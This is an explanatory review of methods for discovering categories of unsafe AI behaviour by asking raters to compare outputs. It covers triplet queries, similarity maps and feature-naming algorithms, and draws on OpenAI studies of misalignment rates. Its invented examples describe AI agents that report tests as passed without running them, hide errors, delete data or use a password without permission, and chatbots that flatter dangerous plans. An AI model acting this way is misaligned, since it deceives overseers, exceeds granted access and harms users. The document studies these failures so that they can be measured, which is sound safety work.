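# Finding categories of unsafe AI behaviour by asking people to compare outputs

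## What does it mean to discover categories of unsafe behaviour by asking raters?

AI systems, such as chatbots and agents that carry out tasks with software tools, sometimes do things that could harm the people who rely on them. Many of these failures recur. For example, an agent that falsely claims to have finished a task for one person will probably do the same to someone else. Developers and researchers therefore keep organised lists of these failures, called taxonomies, and use them to measure how safe a system is. These lists include only failures that somebody has already noticed or imagined. One way to find the missing ones is to show people a set of outputs, ask which are alike and how, and build categories from the answers.

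Most of the methods come from research on crowdsourcing, in which many online workers do small tasks. Researchers tested them on images, letters and video clips, so their value for unsafe AI behaviour is partly inferred.

A rater is a person, either an expert or a crowd worker, who judges AI outputs. An output is what the rater sees, which may be a reply, a conversation or the record of an agent's actions. A failure is one output in which the system did something wrong, and it is an unsafe failure if it could cause harm. A failure category is a kind of failure that turns up across many outputs.

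### Counting and discovering

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll describe work at OpenAI that counted unsafe behaviour against a fixed list on a large scale. They drew about 100,000 conversations at random from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users of a free ChatGPT service agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to these conversations, and one of the five, GPT-5 Thinking, also graded all the replies on 19 categories. Eleven categories concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as help with violent wrongdoing. The other eight concern misalignment, which here covers conduct such as lying about tools or presenting guesses as certain.

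The aim was to learn whether outsiders could estimate failure rates without access to OpenAI's private traffic, and they could do so fairly well. Rates on WildChat correlated with those in real use (0.65), across categories that ranged from very rare to common. A sample of 100,000 replies can also catch rare failures, since one that occurs in three replies out of 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

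But a grader with 19 questions can only detect the failures those questions cover. A reply that goes wrong in some other way passes every question and lowers the measured failure rate. For example, the list includes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and a grader working from an older list would have had no question about it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that measuring a new type of behaviour requires knowing which harms to measure.

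OpenAI's procedure separates finding categories of misbehaviour from counting how often they occur. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, first run an automated audit that looks for unfamiliar misbehaviour. They add what it finds to the taxonomy and fix a grading instruction for each category before they count. After release, they check whether the taxonomy missed anything important. For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 conversations found no new type of misbehaviour, so they conclude that no new type occurs in more than about 0.003% of traffic. This assumes that the audit catches every type that appears at least ten times. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the support for this assumption is thin, since it comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught in retrospect.

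Removing the list is not enough to produce a taxonomy either. In a separate run, Sheahan and Carroll gave replies from 15 models to a model judge and asked whether each contained anything the judge considered misaligned. The judge returned a yes or no, a short justification and a description of the problem. That was enough to rank the models, but not to determine which descriptions referred to the same failure, as a taxonomy must. *Crowdclustering*, by Gomes, Welinder and colleagues, makes the same distinction for collections of images, between asking workers to classify items into established categories and asking them to define the categories.

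### Eight failures and two ways to group them

An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose an investigator has collected these eight failures.

| | Failure | What it harms | What the AI did wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An agent reports tests as passed without running them | Work, data or systems | Gave a false or misleading account |
| B | An agent deletes rows from a database without asking | Work, data or systems | Acted without permission |
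| C | A chatbot promises background work it cannot do | Work, data or systems | Gave a false or misleading account |
| D | A chatbot states a wrong drug dose with confidence | A person | Gave a false or misleading account |
| E | A chatbot praises a user's dangerous plan | A person | Encouraged a harmful choice |
| F | An agent uses a password that nobody gave it | Work, data or systems | Acted without permission |
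| G | A chatbot urges a lonely user to drop their friends | A person | Encouraged a harmful choice |
| H | An agent hides an error in its summary | Work, data or systems | Gave a false or misleading account |

Williams and colleagues give definitions for 20 categories, which closely overlap with the 19. Failure A fits their category for claiming to have completed a task, C fits the one for claiming background work, and G fits "emotional reliance". No category covers B or F, so a grader that checked all 20 definitions would not flag an agent that deleted data and borrowed a password.

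The table's last two columns give two sensible taxonomies. Grouping by harm puts D, E and G in one group and A, B, C, F and H in another. Grouping by what the AI did wrong gives three groups: A, C, D and H; B and F; and E and G. The wrong drug dose shows why people might prefer different taxonomies. Someone responsible for patients wants it next to the dangerous plan, since either could injure a person, while an engineer trying to make a model more truthful wants it next to the invented test results.

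Published taxonomies also differ in whether they sort by harm or by behaviour. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) lists nine types of harm, including physical, psychological and financial damage. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts language-model failures into ten categories of misbehaviour, including misinformation and privacy violation. Both taxonomies allow several labels for one incident, and Abercrombie and colleagues expect to keep adding to their list.

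Both also worked from records of real incidents. Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed more than 700 incidents because they suspected that risk lists derived from regulation and theory miss what goes wrong in practice. This brings both closer to discovering categories, but public reports are unlikely to include failures that are hard to notice, such as an agent leaving an error out of a summary.

### Four questions to put to a rater

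The simplest request is the same-or-different query, which asks a rater whether two outputs belong to the same category. The rater doesn't need a list of categories, so the query is useful when no list exists. But the rater does need to understand both outputs, which can lead to more errors. *Semisupervised Clustering by Queries and Locally Encodable Source Coding* (Mazumdar and Pal, 2019) reports a small experiment in which ten volunteers judged 1,000 pairs drawn from 100 action films and 100 romantic films, without looking anything up. They made 105 errors when asked whether both films were action films, and 234 when asked whether the two films shared a genre. A volunteer who recognised one film as romantic could answer "no" to the first question without knowing the other film, but the genre question required knowing both.

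Naming a category makes the rater's work easier, but in discovery the investigator has no name to offer yet. Raters need relevant knowledge to compare AI failures too, since a rater who does not know the correct dose cannot see what D has in common with A. The answers also produce groups without labels, so if A, C, D and H end up together, the investigator has to work out why.

Eight outputs make 28 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500, but the investigator can infer many of the raters' answers from their other answers. If output A matches C and C matches H, then A probably matches H.

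In a triplet query, a rater judges whether output *a* is more like *b* or *c*. Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, prefer this to asking for a similarity score, because it tires people less and avoids having to reconcile different people's use of the scale. It also works when no two items match exactly. For example, a rater who says D is more like A than E is probably attending to the false statement, while one who chooses E is probably attending to the danger to a person. The investigator has to guess at these reasons, because the answer shows only which output the rater finds more similar, not why or how similar the outputs are.

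People often disagree on triplets. Two workers who saw the same random triplet of letters gave the same answer 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was 65% for floor tiles and 68% for neckties. If every question divided the workers in the same proportion, 58% agreement would mean a 70–30 split (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58) and 68% would mean an 80–20 split. The answers therefore contain some signal, but it takes many of them to detect it. The number of possible questions also grows fast, from 168 triplet queries for eight outputs to 485,100 for 100 outputs.

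Demiralp, Bernstein and Heer (2014) compared triplets with pair ratings and spatial arrangement, using visual elements of the kind found in charts. Triplets gave the most consistent results but took the most time and cost the most money. Even so, workers in Tamuz and colleagues' experiments completed 50 triplet comparisons in about two minutes. Raters won't be able to compare agents' work that quickly, because each triplet would contain three records, and Williams and colleagues note that a typical record can involve hundreds of tool calls.

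Unlike these two queries, the two-out-of-three query asks raters for a description. In *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015) show a rater three items and ask for something that two of them share and the third lacks. Given A, F and H, a rater might write "misreports its own work", which holds for A and H but not for F. "Involves an agent" would not count, because it holds for all three. They require a contrast because people who tag items one at a time tend to write things that fit every item in the set. The investigator gets a candidate name and learns which two outputs it fits, but the rater has to put a difference into words, which is harder than clicking on the more similar picture.

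In a sorting task, the rater sees a whole set at once and divides it into as many groups as seem right. Gomes and colleagues had workers sort small sets of images this way, without category definitions or examples. Workers could leave an odd image on its own. Sorting the eight failures once gives that rater's judgement on all 28 pairs. But the rater has to keep every item in view, and the time a sort takes rises faster than the number of items.

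There is some evidence on whether sorting is a worthwhile trade-off, but none of it comes from AI failures. *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks* (2018) describes sorting as faster but less accurate than rating every pair, and cites a comparison on 40 sounds. In *CrowdER* (2012), which concerns duplicate database records, crowd workers finished a grouping task in about 15% less time than a pair-comparison task on one set of products. Fewer workers took on the grouping tasks, perhaps because the interface was unfamiliar.

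Sorting also makes the choice of criterion visible. One rater may sort by the table's harm column and another by its last column, and neither is wrong. Gomes and colleagues give the example of one worker who separates tall objects from short ones while another separates red from blue.

### Maps, groups and properties

The raw answers are a long list of small judgments, and the investigator has to turn them into something with a shape.

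One possibility is a map, or embedding, that gives each output a position in space so that similar outputs lie close together. Tamuz and colleagues calculate the positions from the raters' answers alone, without processing the pictures, so the map can reflect things that raters know but the items do not show. In the experiment with letters, it captured the difference between vowels and consonants, which does not depend on the letters' shapes. On a map of the eight failures, D might lie between A, C and H on one side and E and G on the other.

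A cluster is a group of items that are more like one another than like the rest. Clusters are easy to list and count, but if each output can belong to only one, the investigator has to decide where D goes. Clusters also suit some material better than others, and it is doubtful whether AI failures form separate clusters at all.

Features avoid the forced choice. A feature is a yes-or-no property of an output, and one output can have many, so D can be both "a false statement" and "a danger to a person". Zou and colleagues point out that features can be much more compact than clusters. Ten independent features allow 1,024 combinations, each of which might need its own cluster.

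### What a discovery method has to deliver

Whichever query the investigator picks, the result has to include groups, descriptions that other people can apply, and evidence that the groups recur.

Groups without descriptions are of little use for counting. In OpenAI's procedure, a new category starts to matter once someone has written a grading instruction for it, and "like A, C and H" is not an instruction. Whether a description is good enough is best judged by people who did not write it. Abercrombie and colleagues partly tested their definitions by collecting over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, then revised them where annotators disagreed. However, the annotators all belonged to the working group building the taxonomy, so it remains unknown how well outsiders could apply the definitions.

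A group can also appear only because of which outputs were compared. B and F both fit the description "acts without permission", but two cases that an investigator happened to collect can't show that agents do this regularly. To show that, the investigator has to find new cases that fit the description among outputs that weren't used to form it. Calculator hacking meets this standard. Sheahan and Carroll found it in GPT-5.1's replies to the WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the one in actual use, even though those conversations took place more than a year before the model existed.

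## How do similarity comparisons become a map, and which should be asked next?

Active similarity learning is a way to measure how alike items are by asking people to compare them, choosing each comparison based on earlier answers. Much of this work builds on the method of Tamuz and colleagues, who call the resulting table of similarities a "crowd kernel" and tested the method only on pictures.

The method uses triplet queries ("is *a* more like *b* or *c*?"), so raters don't have to agree on a scale. *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) also cites evidence that people are better at comparisons than at fine-grained numerical judgements. It adds that people can find long runs of comparisons tedious, which may lead to mistakes.

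Nobody can ask every triplet query. Each query compares one item with two others, so *n* items produce *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 queries, and doubling the number of items multiplies the queries by roughly eight. For 1,000 items there are about 500 million, which would take one person 38 years without a break at the pace of Tamuz and colleagues' workers. The investigator therefore needs a model that predicts the answers to queries nobody asked, and a rule for choosing the few to ask.

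### From answers to positions

The model gives each item a point in space, typically with three coordinates. If d(a,b) is the squared distance between *a* and *b*, the probability that a rater chooses *b* is

P(b) = (μ + d(a,c)) / (2μ + d(a,b) + d(a,c))

where μ (mu) is a small positive number that the investigator sets. With μ at 0.5, d(a,b) at 1 and d(a,c) at 3, the probability is 3.5/5, or 0.70. In other words, the model predicts that 70% of raters will choose the nearer item and 30% the farther one. If *b* and *c* are equally far from *a*, it predicts an even split.

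Without μ, the same distances would give 3/4, or 75%. Only the ratio of the distances would matter, so shrinking or stretching the whole map wouldn't change any prediction, and the calculation would be unstable. Tamuz and colleagues prevent this by adding μ and by placing every point at distance 1 from the centre, so squared distances can't exceed 4. With μ at 0.5, the model never predicts more than 90% agreement, even if *b* coincides with *a* and *c* is on the opposite side of the map.

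To fit the map, a computer starts from random positions and moves the points to make the raters' answers as probable as possible. Each answer adds a penalty of log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that answer. In the example above, choosing *b* adds 0.51 bits and choosing *c* adds 1.74. If 70% of raters choose *b*, the lowest average penalty comes from distances that predict exactly 70%. Disagreement between raters is therefore useful, because the size of the split gives information about distance that a single answer does not.

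The computer may not find the best map. Tamuz and colleagues prove that a version of their procedure comes close to the best possible predictions in the long run, but their proof puts no limit on the number of dimensions. For maps with a fixed number of dimensions, *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) shows that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no efficient method is likely to exist that can always distinguish a set of triplets that some map fits almost perfectly from a set that no map fits much better than coin tosses. The conjecture is unproved but widely assumed in the theory of computation. The result concerns the worst case, and answers from real raters may be much easier to fit, but it does mean that a poor fit is weak evidence that the raters' answers had no pattern. A sensible check is to hold back some answers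 and see whether the map predicts them.

### Choosing the next query

Tamuz and colleagues' procedure runs as follows:

1. Ask ten randomly chosen triplet queries about each item.
2. Fit a map to all the answers so far.
3. For each item, work out which positions on the map are still plausible.
4. For each item, ask the query whose answer should narrow down those positions the most.
5. Go back to step 2, and repeat about 25 times.

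Step 3 treats the positions of all the other items as known and assumes that the item being placed shares one of them. With the eight invented failures, the wrong drug dose (D) would have seven candidate positions, all equally likely at first. Each answer about D then makes a candidate more likely if the answer was probable from that position, and less likely otherwise. In step 4, the computer scores a random sample of pairs because scoring every pair takes too long.

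The score is the information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the item's position. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose D has only two possible positions left, both equally likely. One is among the false accounts (A, C and H), and the other is beside the failures that encourage a harmful choice (E and G). The probabilities below are invented to show how three queries compare.

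| Query | Chance of first answer if D is among the false accounts | Chance of first answer if D is beside E and G | Overall chance of first answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is D more like A or E? | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| Is D more like B or F? | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Is D more like H or B? | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.15 bits |

If a rater answers "A" to the first query, the chance that D belongs among the false accounts rises from 50% to 90%. This reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so the answer gives 0.53 bits of information. The answer "E" gives the same amount. The answer to the second query is just as hard to predict, but it gives no information about where D belongs. B and F are both cases of acting without permission and D resembles neither, so raters would choose between them more or less at random wherever D belonged. The answer to the third query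 is easier to predict than the answer to the second, yet it gives more information. Always asking the query with the most uncertain answer would therefore waste some of the raters' time.

Canal, Fenu and Rozell (2019), in *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning*, write the same quantity as the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the positions were known. This makes it clearer that the best query is one whose answer the investigator can't predict but which raters would answer consistently.

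The formula for P(b) affects which queries are selected, as well as the fit. Tamuz and colleagues also tried a logistic model, a common alternative that depends on differences rather than ratios. It fitted the answers well and recovered features such as stripes, but it selected poor queries. In their example, the goal is to find out whether someone's hair has length *x* or *x* + 1. It makes sense to compare that person with people whose hair has those two lengths, but the logistic model would choose a bald person and someone with hair about twice as long.

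The preference for consistent answers has a drawback for discovering failure categories. If half the raters compared failures by what the AI did wrong and half by whom it could harm, the question "Is D more like A or E?" would divide them evenly, however often the investigator asked it. Tamuz and colleagues assume for simplicity that all raters are identical. An even split then means that D lies halfway between A and E, which gives the selection rule no basis for repeating the question. But an investigator building a taxonomy would want to know that raters have two sensible ways of grouping the same failures.

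### Results on letters, tiles and ties

The tests covered 26 letters, 223 flags, 433 floor tiles, 300 products from a tie shop, and a mixed set of 225 ties, tiles and flags. Tamuz and colleagues measured a map's quality with a version of Twenty Questions. One part of the system selected a hidden item, and another made 20 triplet queries about it and then ranked all the items by how likely each was to be the hidden one. A map scored better if the hidden item ranked higher on average.

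On the mixed set, 10 random and 12 adaptively selected triplets per item did as well as 35 random ones, so random selection needed about 60% more answers. The saving is useful but modest, and Tamuz and colleagues expect little advantage from adaptive selection when there are very few answers or very many. Across their collections, 30 to 40 triplets per item were enough for a good map.

The answers were noisy. The 58% agreement on letters fits a split of about 70–30 on every triplet. Tamuz and colleagues instead take it to mean that about 25% of answers go against the majority, since 0.75² is 0.56. But this counts only the cases in which both workers side with the majority. They also agree when both side with the minority, which would bring the expected agreement to 63%.

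But the split may vary between triplets. Workers would also agree 58% of the time if they were unanimous on 16% of the triplets and guessed on the rest. Adaptive selection would help far more then, because it could focus on the triplets that have a clear answer. An investigator working with AI failures could find out which case applies by first giving a few hundred triplets to several raters each.

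To see what the maps had captured, Tamuz and colleagues labelled some items and trained a simple classifier to separate the labels by position. It separated striped from unstriped flags without error, and its only mistake in separating vowels from consonants was the letter *c*. However, they often chose items that were easy to label, leaving out the letter *y*, for example, and flags that someone might call either striped or not. The results show that the maps contained these distinctions, but they give little evidence about borderline items, and a failure such as D is borderline in this way.

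Wording also affects the answers. Workers who were asked only which items were more similar complained, and often wanted to know what "similar" meant. For neckties, Tamuz and colleagues instead asked which of two would be the better substitute for one that was out of stock. They did not test how much the wording mattered, but *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea. In that study, people compared 46 round objects, such as fruit and balls, by either size or kind, and the two instructions produced different maps of the same objects.

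An investigator could also ask raters which two failures the same repair would prevent, or which two would hurt the same people. Either question would probably make raters more consistent, but it would also fix in advance how the taxonomy divides failures. Leaving the basis for comparison open allows more ways of dividing them but requires more answers.

### The cost for AI outputs

With 10 random and 25 adaptively selected triplets per item, a map of 1,000 AI outputs would need 35,000 comparisons. For pictures, at 2.4 seconds per comparison, that would take about 23 hours. If each AI output takes one minute to read and every triplet contains three new ones, the total is 1,750 hours, or most of a year for one full-time rater. At five minutes per output, which may be optimistic for a long agent record, it is 8,750 hours.

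Quality checks add to the number of comparisons needed. Tamuz and colleagues found that a small number of workers gave most of the seemingly random answers. They identified these workers by making 20% of each task out of triplets on which nearly everyone agreed.

The simplest way to reduce the raters' work is to compare fewer outputs. A hundred outputs need 3,500 comparisons, which would take five experts about a week at three minutes per comparison. Another way is to let raters reuse what they have read. Someone who has read 12 outputs can answer any of 660 triplet queries about them without reading another. However, the selection rule can then choose only among those 660 and may have to skip better queries that involve other outputs.

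### How few comparisons could be enough?

A better selection rule can't reduce the number of comparisons indefinitely. Jamieson and Nowak prove that determining a map of *n* items in *d* dimensions takes at least on the order of *d n* log *n* comparisons, even if raters never make mistakes. Each answer to a triplet query gives at most one bit, so the proof works by counting the bits needed to specify a map. For example, if ten items have known positions on a line, there are only 46 ways to rank them by distance from an eleventh item, whereas ten unrelated items have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Telling 46 possibilities apart takes at least six yes-or-no answers. The number of possible rankings grows with the number of dimensions, and adding up the bits for each new item gives the bound.

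They also propose an algorithm that skips any comparison whose answer can be inferred from earlier ones. They conjecture that the number of comparisons it uses is within a constant factor of the minimum, but they tested it only on simulated sets of up to 30 items. By contrast, they prove that choosing comparisons at random requires on the order of *n*³ of them, which is nearly all.

This result is about getting every ordering exactly right, so it doesn't rule out random selection for a less exact map. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) shows that random triplets on the order of *d n* log *n* are enough to predict new answers well, even when raters make errors. Its bound on the excess error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so halving the bound takes four times as many answers. A taxonomy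 needs only good prediction, since it doesn't matter whether the 400th most similar failure is really closer than the 401st. The result also fits the modest saving that Tamuz and colleagues found on pictures.

In practice, *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) recommends starting with *d n* log *n* triplets or twice that number. For 1,000 outputs in three dimensions, this gives about 21,000 or 41,000, on either side of the 35,000 above. More recently, Studdiford and colleagues collected 2,500 answers from language models for each two-dimensional map of their 46 objects. The same multiple of *d n* log *n* would mean about 150,000 answers for 1,000 outputs in three dimensions. Failures may also differ in more ways than ties do, and with ten dimensions the recommended starting point rises to about 69,000 or 138,000.

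Adaptive selection may help more with rare categories than these averages suggest. If a category has ten members among 1,000 outputs, a random triplet query about one member includes another less than 2% of the time. After 35 such queries, there is still a 53% chance that none has included another member. Tamuz and colleagues describe an idealised case in which items belong to the branches of a tree. Random selection then needs a number of queries proportional to the number of groups, while adaptive selection can work down from broad groups to narrow ones, so the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. It is unclear whether this advantage holds with real raters, because their Twenty Questions measure is an average over all items and would barely change if the map failed to place ten related outputs together.

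### Using what a computer can already measure

The crowd kernel uses only raters' answers. *Active Perceptual Similarity Modeling with Auxiliary Information* (Heim, Berger and colleagues, 2015) reduces the number of queries by adding features already available for each item. For AI outputs, these might include the numbers a text model uses to represent a transcript, or simple facts such as whether an agent used tools.

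Their method builds each item's position from two parts. The first is the item's features, each multiplied by a weight of zero or more. The computer learns the weights from the raters' answers, so a feature that raters ignore can get a weight of zero. It then fixes the weights and adds the second part, a set of free coordinates like those in the crowd kernel, to account for similarities that the features miss.

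Features can help even when they predict similarity poorly on their own. On 73 photographs of food, similarity based only on six taste ratings predicted the wrong answer 46% of the time, barely better than chance. Combining the features with the comparisons consistently produced fewer errors than the crowd kernel. The combined method gave a large weight to sweetness and often none to sourness or spiciness, which varied little in that set.

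Heim and colleagues also collected answers to all 296,310 possible triplets of 85 shoe pictures, with three workers answering each. Image features alone were wrong 39% of the time, and most of the methods beat that after two rounds of one query per shoe. The combined method again did better than the crowd kernel, but adaptive selection had only a small advantage over random selection. All three workers agreed on 82% of the triplets. If every triplet divided people in the same proportion, the split would be about 94–6. Triplets can therefore produce much more consistent answers than they did for letters and ties.

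The experiments also show why it helps to begin with random queries. In a simulation with 250 items, Heim and colleagues started adaptive selection after only one random query per item. Adaptive selection did worse than random selection for the first few rounds, because the estimated positions were too inaccurate to give reliable information gains. The version with features recovered by the fourth round and then had the lowest error.

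For AI failures, the danger is that text features mostly reflect the topic. A wrong dose and a flattering reply about a crash diet might be placed close together because both concern health. If raters ignore topic, the weights can correct for this, but only if the features also record something about what went wrong. A text model may represent two test reports almost identically even though one agent ran the tests and the other did not. The free coordinates would then have to capture that difference from raters' comparisons, so the features would save fewer comparisons. Features would still give new outputs a rough position before anyone had compared them. In the crowd kernel, every new item needs its own comparisons, which cost about 15 cents for a picture.

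### Ranking several items at once

Another way to save time is to learn more from each query. Canal and colleagues ask raters to rank several items by their similarity to a reference item. Their rule selects queries based on what an answer would reveal about every item in the query, while Tamuz and colleagues' crowd kernel rule uses only what it would reveal about the reference item. In simulations, Canal and colleagues' rule produced better maps.

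They then put 192,000 queries about food pictures to more than 7,000 crowd workers. Adaptive selection did better than random selection, and queries with five pictures did better than triplets for the same working time. They did not test the crowd kernel's own rule with these workers. In a separate timing test, response times rose only modestly as queries grew to about seven pictures.

Answers to the five-picture queries were also more consistent with one another. Canal and colleagues suggest that extra items provide context. When *a* resembles *b* in one way and *c* in another, a fourth item can show the rater which way matters. This also has a drawback for discovery, because the choice of outputs to show together could influence the criterion that raters adopt, and so the taxonomy.

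Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measure how much of the saving remains after accounting for the time each query takes. Their task is different, because they use an existing embedding to teach a computer one yes-or-no distinction, such as whether a word is positive or negative. They simulated the answers from human ratings of words and timed crowd workers on each kind of query. The last column is the number of queries multiplied by the time per query.

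| Query | Number needed for 75% accuracy | Seconds per query | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | about 1,300 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | about 500 | 6.5 | 54 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where positive ends | 196 | 17.3 | 57 minutes |

Ranking four words cuts the number of queries by 85% but the time by only about 40%, and picking one example takes about as long in total. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore choose the query that should yield the most information per second. With their interface, this meant ranking ten words, which cut the total time by more than 57%.

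Rankings may have a larger advantage when outputs are long. A triplet query yields at most one bit for three outputs read. Ranking four outputs against a fifth has 24 possible results, so it can yield up to 4.6 bits for five outputs, nearly three times as much per output read. Noisy answers yield less. But raters would have to keep five agent records in mind at once, which is much harder than looking at five pictures of food.

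The queries in *Beyond Labels* fit a later stage of the work. Somebody has to identify misreporting as a category before an investigator can ask which of four outputs most clearly shows an agent misreporting its own work.

### What a map leaves out

Even an accurate map comes without labels. Rotating it changes none of the distances, so its axes have no fixed meaning, and an investigator can't label one "honesty" and another "harm" just by looking at the map. Tamuz and colleagues could show that their map separated vowels from consonants because they already knew the distinction and labelled the letters to match. If A, C and H lie close together, it could be because all three are false accounts or because all three concern work that somebody asked for.

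A map has no boundaries either. A clustering program will divide any set of points into groups, including evenly spread points, and the number of groups often depends on a setting the investigator chose. A small change in that setting might move D into a different group, even though no rater changed an answer.

The map is more dependable as a guide to what to read next. In Tamuz and colleagues' examples, the nearest neighbours of neckties were all other neckties, not bow ties or scarves. An investigator who has found one agent that deleted data without asking could look up its nearest neighbours, then ask raters to describe them, for instance with a two-out-of-three query.

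## How can raters be led to name categories nobody has listed?

A map shows which outputs raters find similar, but an investigator who wants to count a kind of failure also needs a description of it. Asking raters to describe one output at a time can produce descriptions that fit every output. Zou and colleagues showed crowd workers single clips from a set of ten, each a silent video of a man making a sign from American Sign Language, and asked what they saw. Ten workers wrote 33 tags, including "beard", "goatee" and "hand movement". Each tag fitted all ten clips, which show the same bearded man in the same grey sweatshirt, so none of the tags could be used to distinguish the signs.

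People who tag AI outputs one at a time would probably also use labels that fit agent records of every kind, such as "long", "polite" or "about code". But a worker who saw three clips and had to say which two were similar, and why, answered "one handed", which distinguishes some clips from others.

### Which comparisons produce useful names?

The two-out-of-three query resembles a test that the psychologist George Kelly designed to learn how someone sees other people. The George Kelly Society's *Repertory Grid Methods* describes how the respondent considers three people, such as her mother, her father and herself, and names a way two of them are alike but differ from the third. She might answer that she and her mother trust people, while her father is suspicious. In later versions, she also rates everyone else on that quality. Most research finds that a person adds little new information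 after naming about 15 to 20 qualities, which suggests that an investigator who wants more categories should recruit more raters.

The number of items on each side of a comparison also affects what raters name. Patterson, Xu and colleagues (2014), in *The SUN Attribute Database*, asked crowd workers what was present in one group of photographs of places and missing from another. With one photograph on each side, workers picked out trivial details such as a treadmill or a yellow shirt. With many on each side, they could rarely find anything that all of one group had and all of the other lacked. Two photographs on each side worked best. More than 6,000 such tasks produced a list of 102 attributes, after Patterson and colleagues merged near-synonyms such as "dirt" and "soil" by hand.

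In *Flock*, Cheng and Bernstein (2015) used comparisons to find out what separates two known classes, such as honest and fake hotel reviews. A worker saw one example of each, guessed which was which and explained the guess. Hiding the right answer made workers think harder about the differences than showing it did. When Cheng and Bernstein asked directly what makes a joke popular, they got answers like "it makes me laugh".

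An investigator could use the same design to ask what separates unsafe outputs from safe ones. But somebody would first have to sort the outputs that way, and the answers might describe unsafe outputs in general without distinguishing between kinds. A two-out-of-three query needs no such sorting, and all three outputs can be failures.

### Why ask what two outputs share?

An investigator could also ask what sets one of the three outputs apart. This question can draw out features that raters wouldn't mention when asked what two outputs share. If only one of three portraits shows a person in a green scarf, people are unlikely to say that the other two are alike because they lack one, although logically that shared absence is a similarity.

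Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, gives a theory of why the two questions differ. It treats each item as a set of features and calculates the similarity of *a* to *b* as

S(a,b) = θ f(shared features) − α f(features only *a* has) − β f(features only *b* has)

where f measures how prominent the features are, and θ, α and β are weights that depend on the task. Tversky argues that people give shared features more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. In one experiment, 67% of a group said that West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were. In another group, 70% said that the two Germanys were more different from each other. Both answers make sense if people knew more about the Germanys, and so could think of more that they shared and more that divided them.

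Asking raters what two outputs share should therefore lead them to the recurring properties that a category needs. If a rater is asked instead what sets F apart from A and H, they might say "it used a password", which describes a single incident. Zou and colleagues expect the same problem with images, but they did not test the one-out-of-three query on workers.

Tversky's theory also explains a weakness of maps. Two items that are both close to a third on a map can't be very far from each other, even if they have little in common. In Tversky's example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Likewise, the wrong drug dose (D) resembles both the invented test results (A) and the praise for a dangerous plan (E), which have little in common with each other.

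The features people notice depend on what else they are looking at. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky argued that people pay attention to features that divide the set in front of them. Norway pairs naturally with Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary. An investigator can therefore make an obvious feature useless to the rater by choosing the third output. Zou and colleagues' algorithm works this way.

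*On the similarity of features* objects that people identify features by judging similarity, so features can't be a neutral starting point. This applies to AI failures too, since someone who calls both a wrong dose and an invented test result "a false account" has already decided that the two are alike. The description still helps because other people can try to apply it, but it records a judgement they may not share.

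### The Adaptive Triple algorithm

Random triples keep producing the same answers. In Zou and colleagues' trials, 60% of the answers about random triples of sign-language clips concerned whether the signer used one hand or two. If half of a set of faces are male and half female, three random faces include both sexes 75% of the time, and raters can then answer "male" or "female" without looking for other differences.

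Their solution, called Adaptive Triple, combines naming features with labelling. A feature *resolves* a triple if exactly two of the three items have it. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a random triple that no known feature resolves.
2. Ask a rater to name something that two of the items share and the third lacks. The rater may answer that there is nothing.
3. If the rater names a feature, ask workers which items in the whole collection have it.
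4. Remove every triple that the feature resolves, and return to step 1 until no triples are left.

The eight invented failures make 56 triples. Three rounds might go as follows, with invented answers.

| Round | Outputs shown | Rater's answer | Outputs that have the feature | Triples left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, E | An agent did it (A and B) | A, B, F, H | 32 |
| 2 | C, D, E | It gave a false account (C and D) | A, C, D, H | 18 |
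| 3 | B, D, E | It could hurt a person (D and E) | D, E, G | 9 |

The first answer is superficial, but labelling it removes 24 triples in which a rater could have given it again. In the second round all three outputs come from chatbots, so the rater has to look at what they did. The third answer introduces the other way of grouping the failures, by what they harm. A rater could equally have said "a chatbot did it", which reverses the first answer without adding a distinction.

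One of the nine remaining triples is D, E and G. All three could hurt a person and come from chatbots, but only D is false. The algorithm can't finish until a rater has compared them, and the rater would probably answer that E and G encourage a harmful choice. If triples were chosen at random, each query would have a 1-in-56 chance of being this one.

However, the first two features already resolve every triple that contains both A and H, so raters might never name "misreports its own work", even though that description is more useful than "an agent" and "a false account" separately. It would help to add an output in which an agent gives a false account of something other than its own work, because the triple of that output with A and H would still be unresolved.

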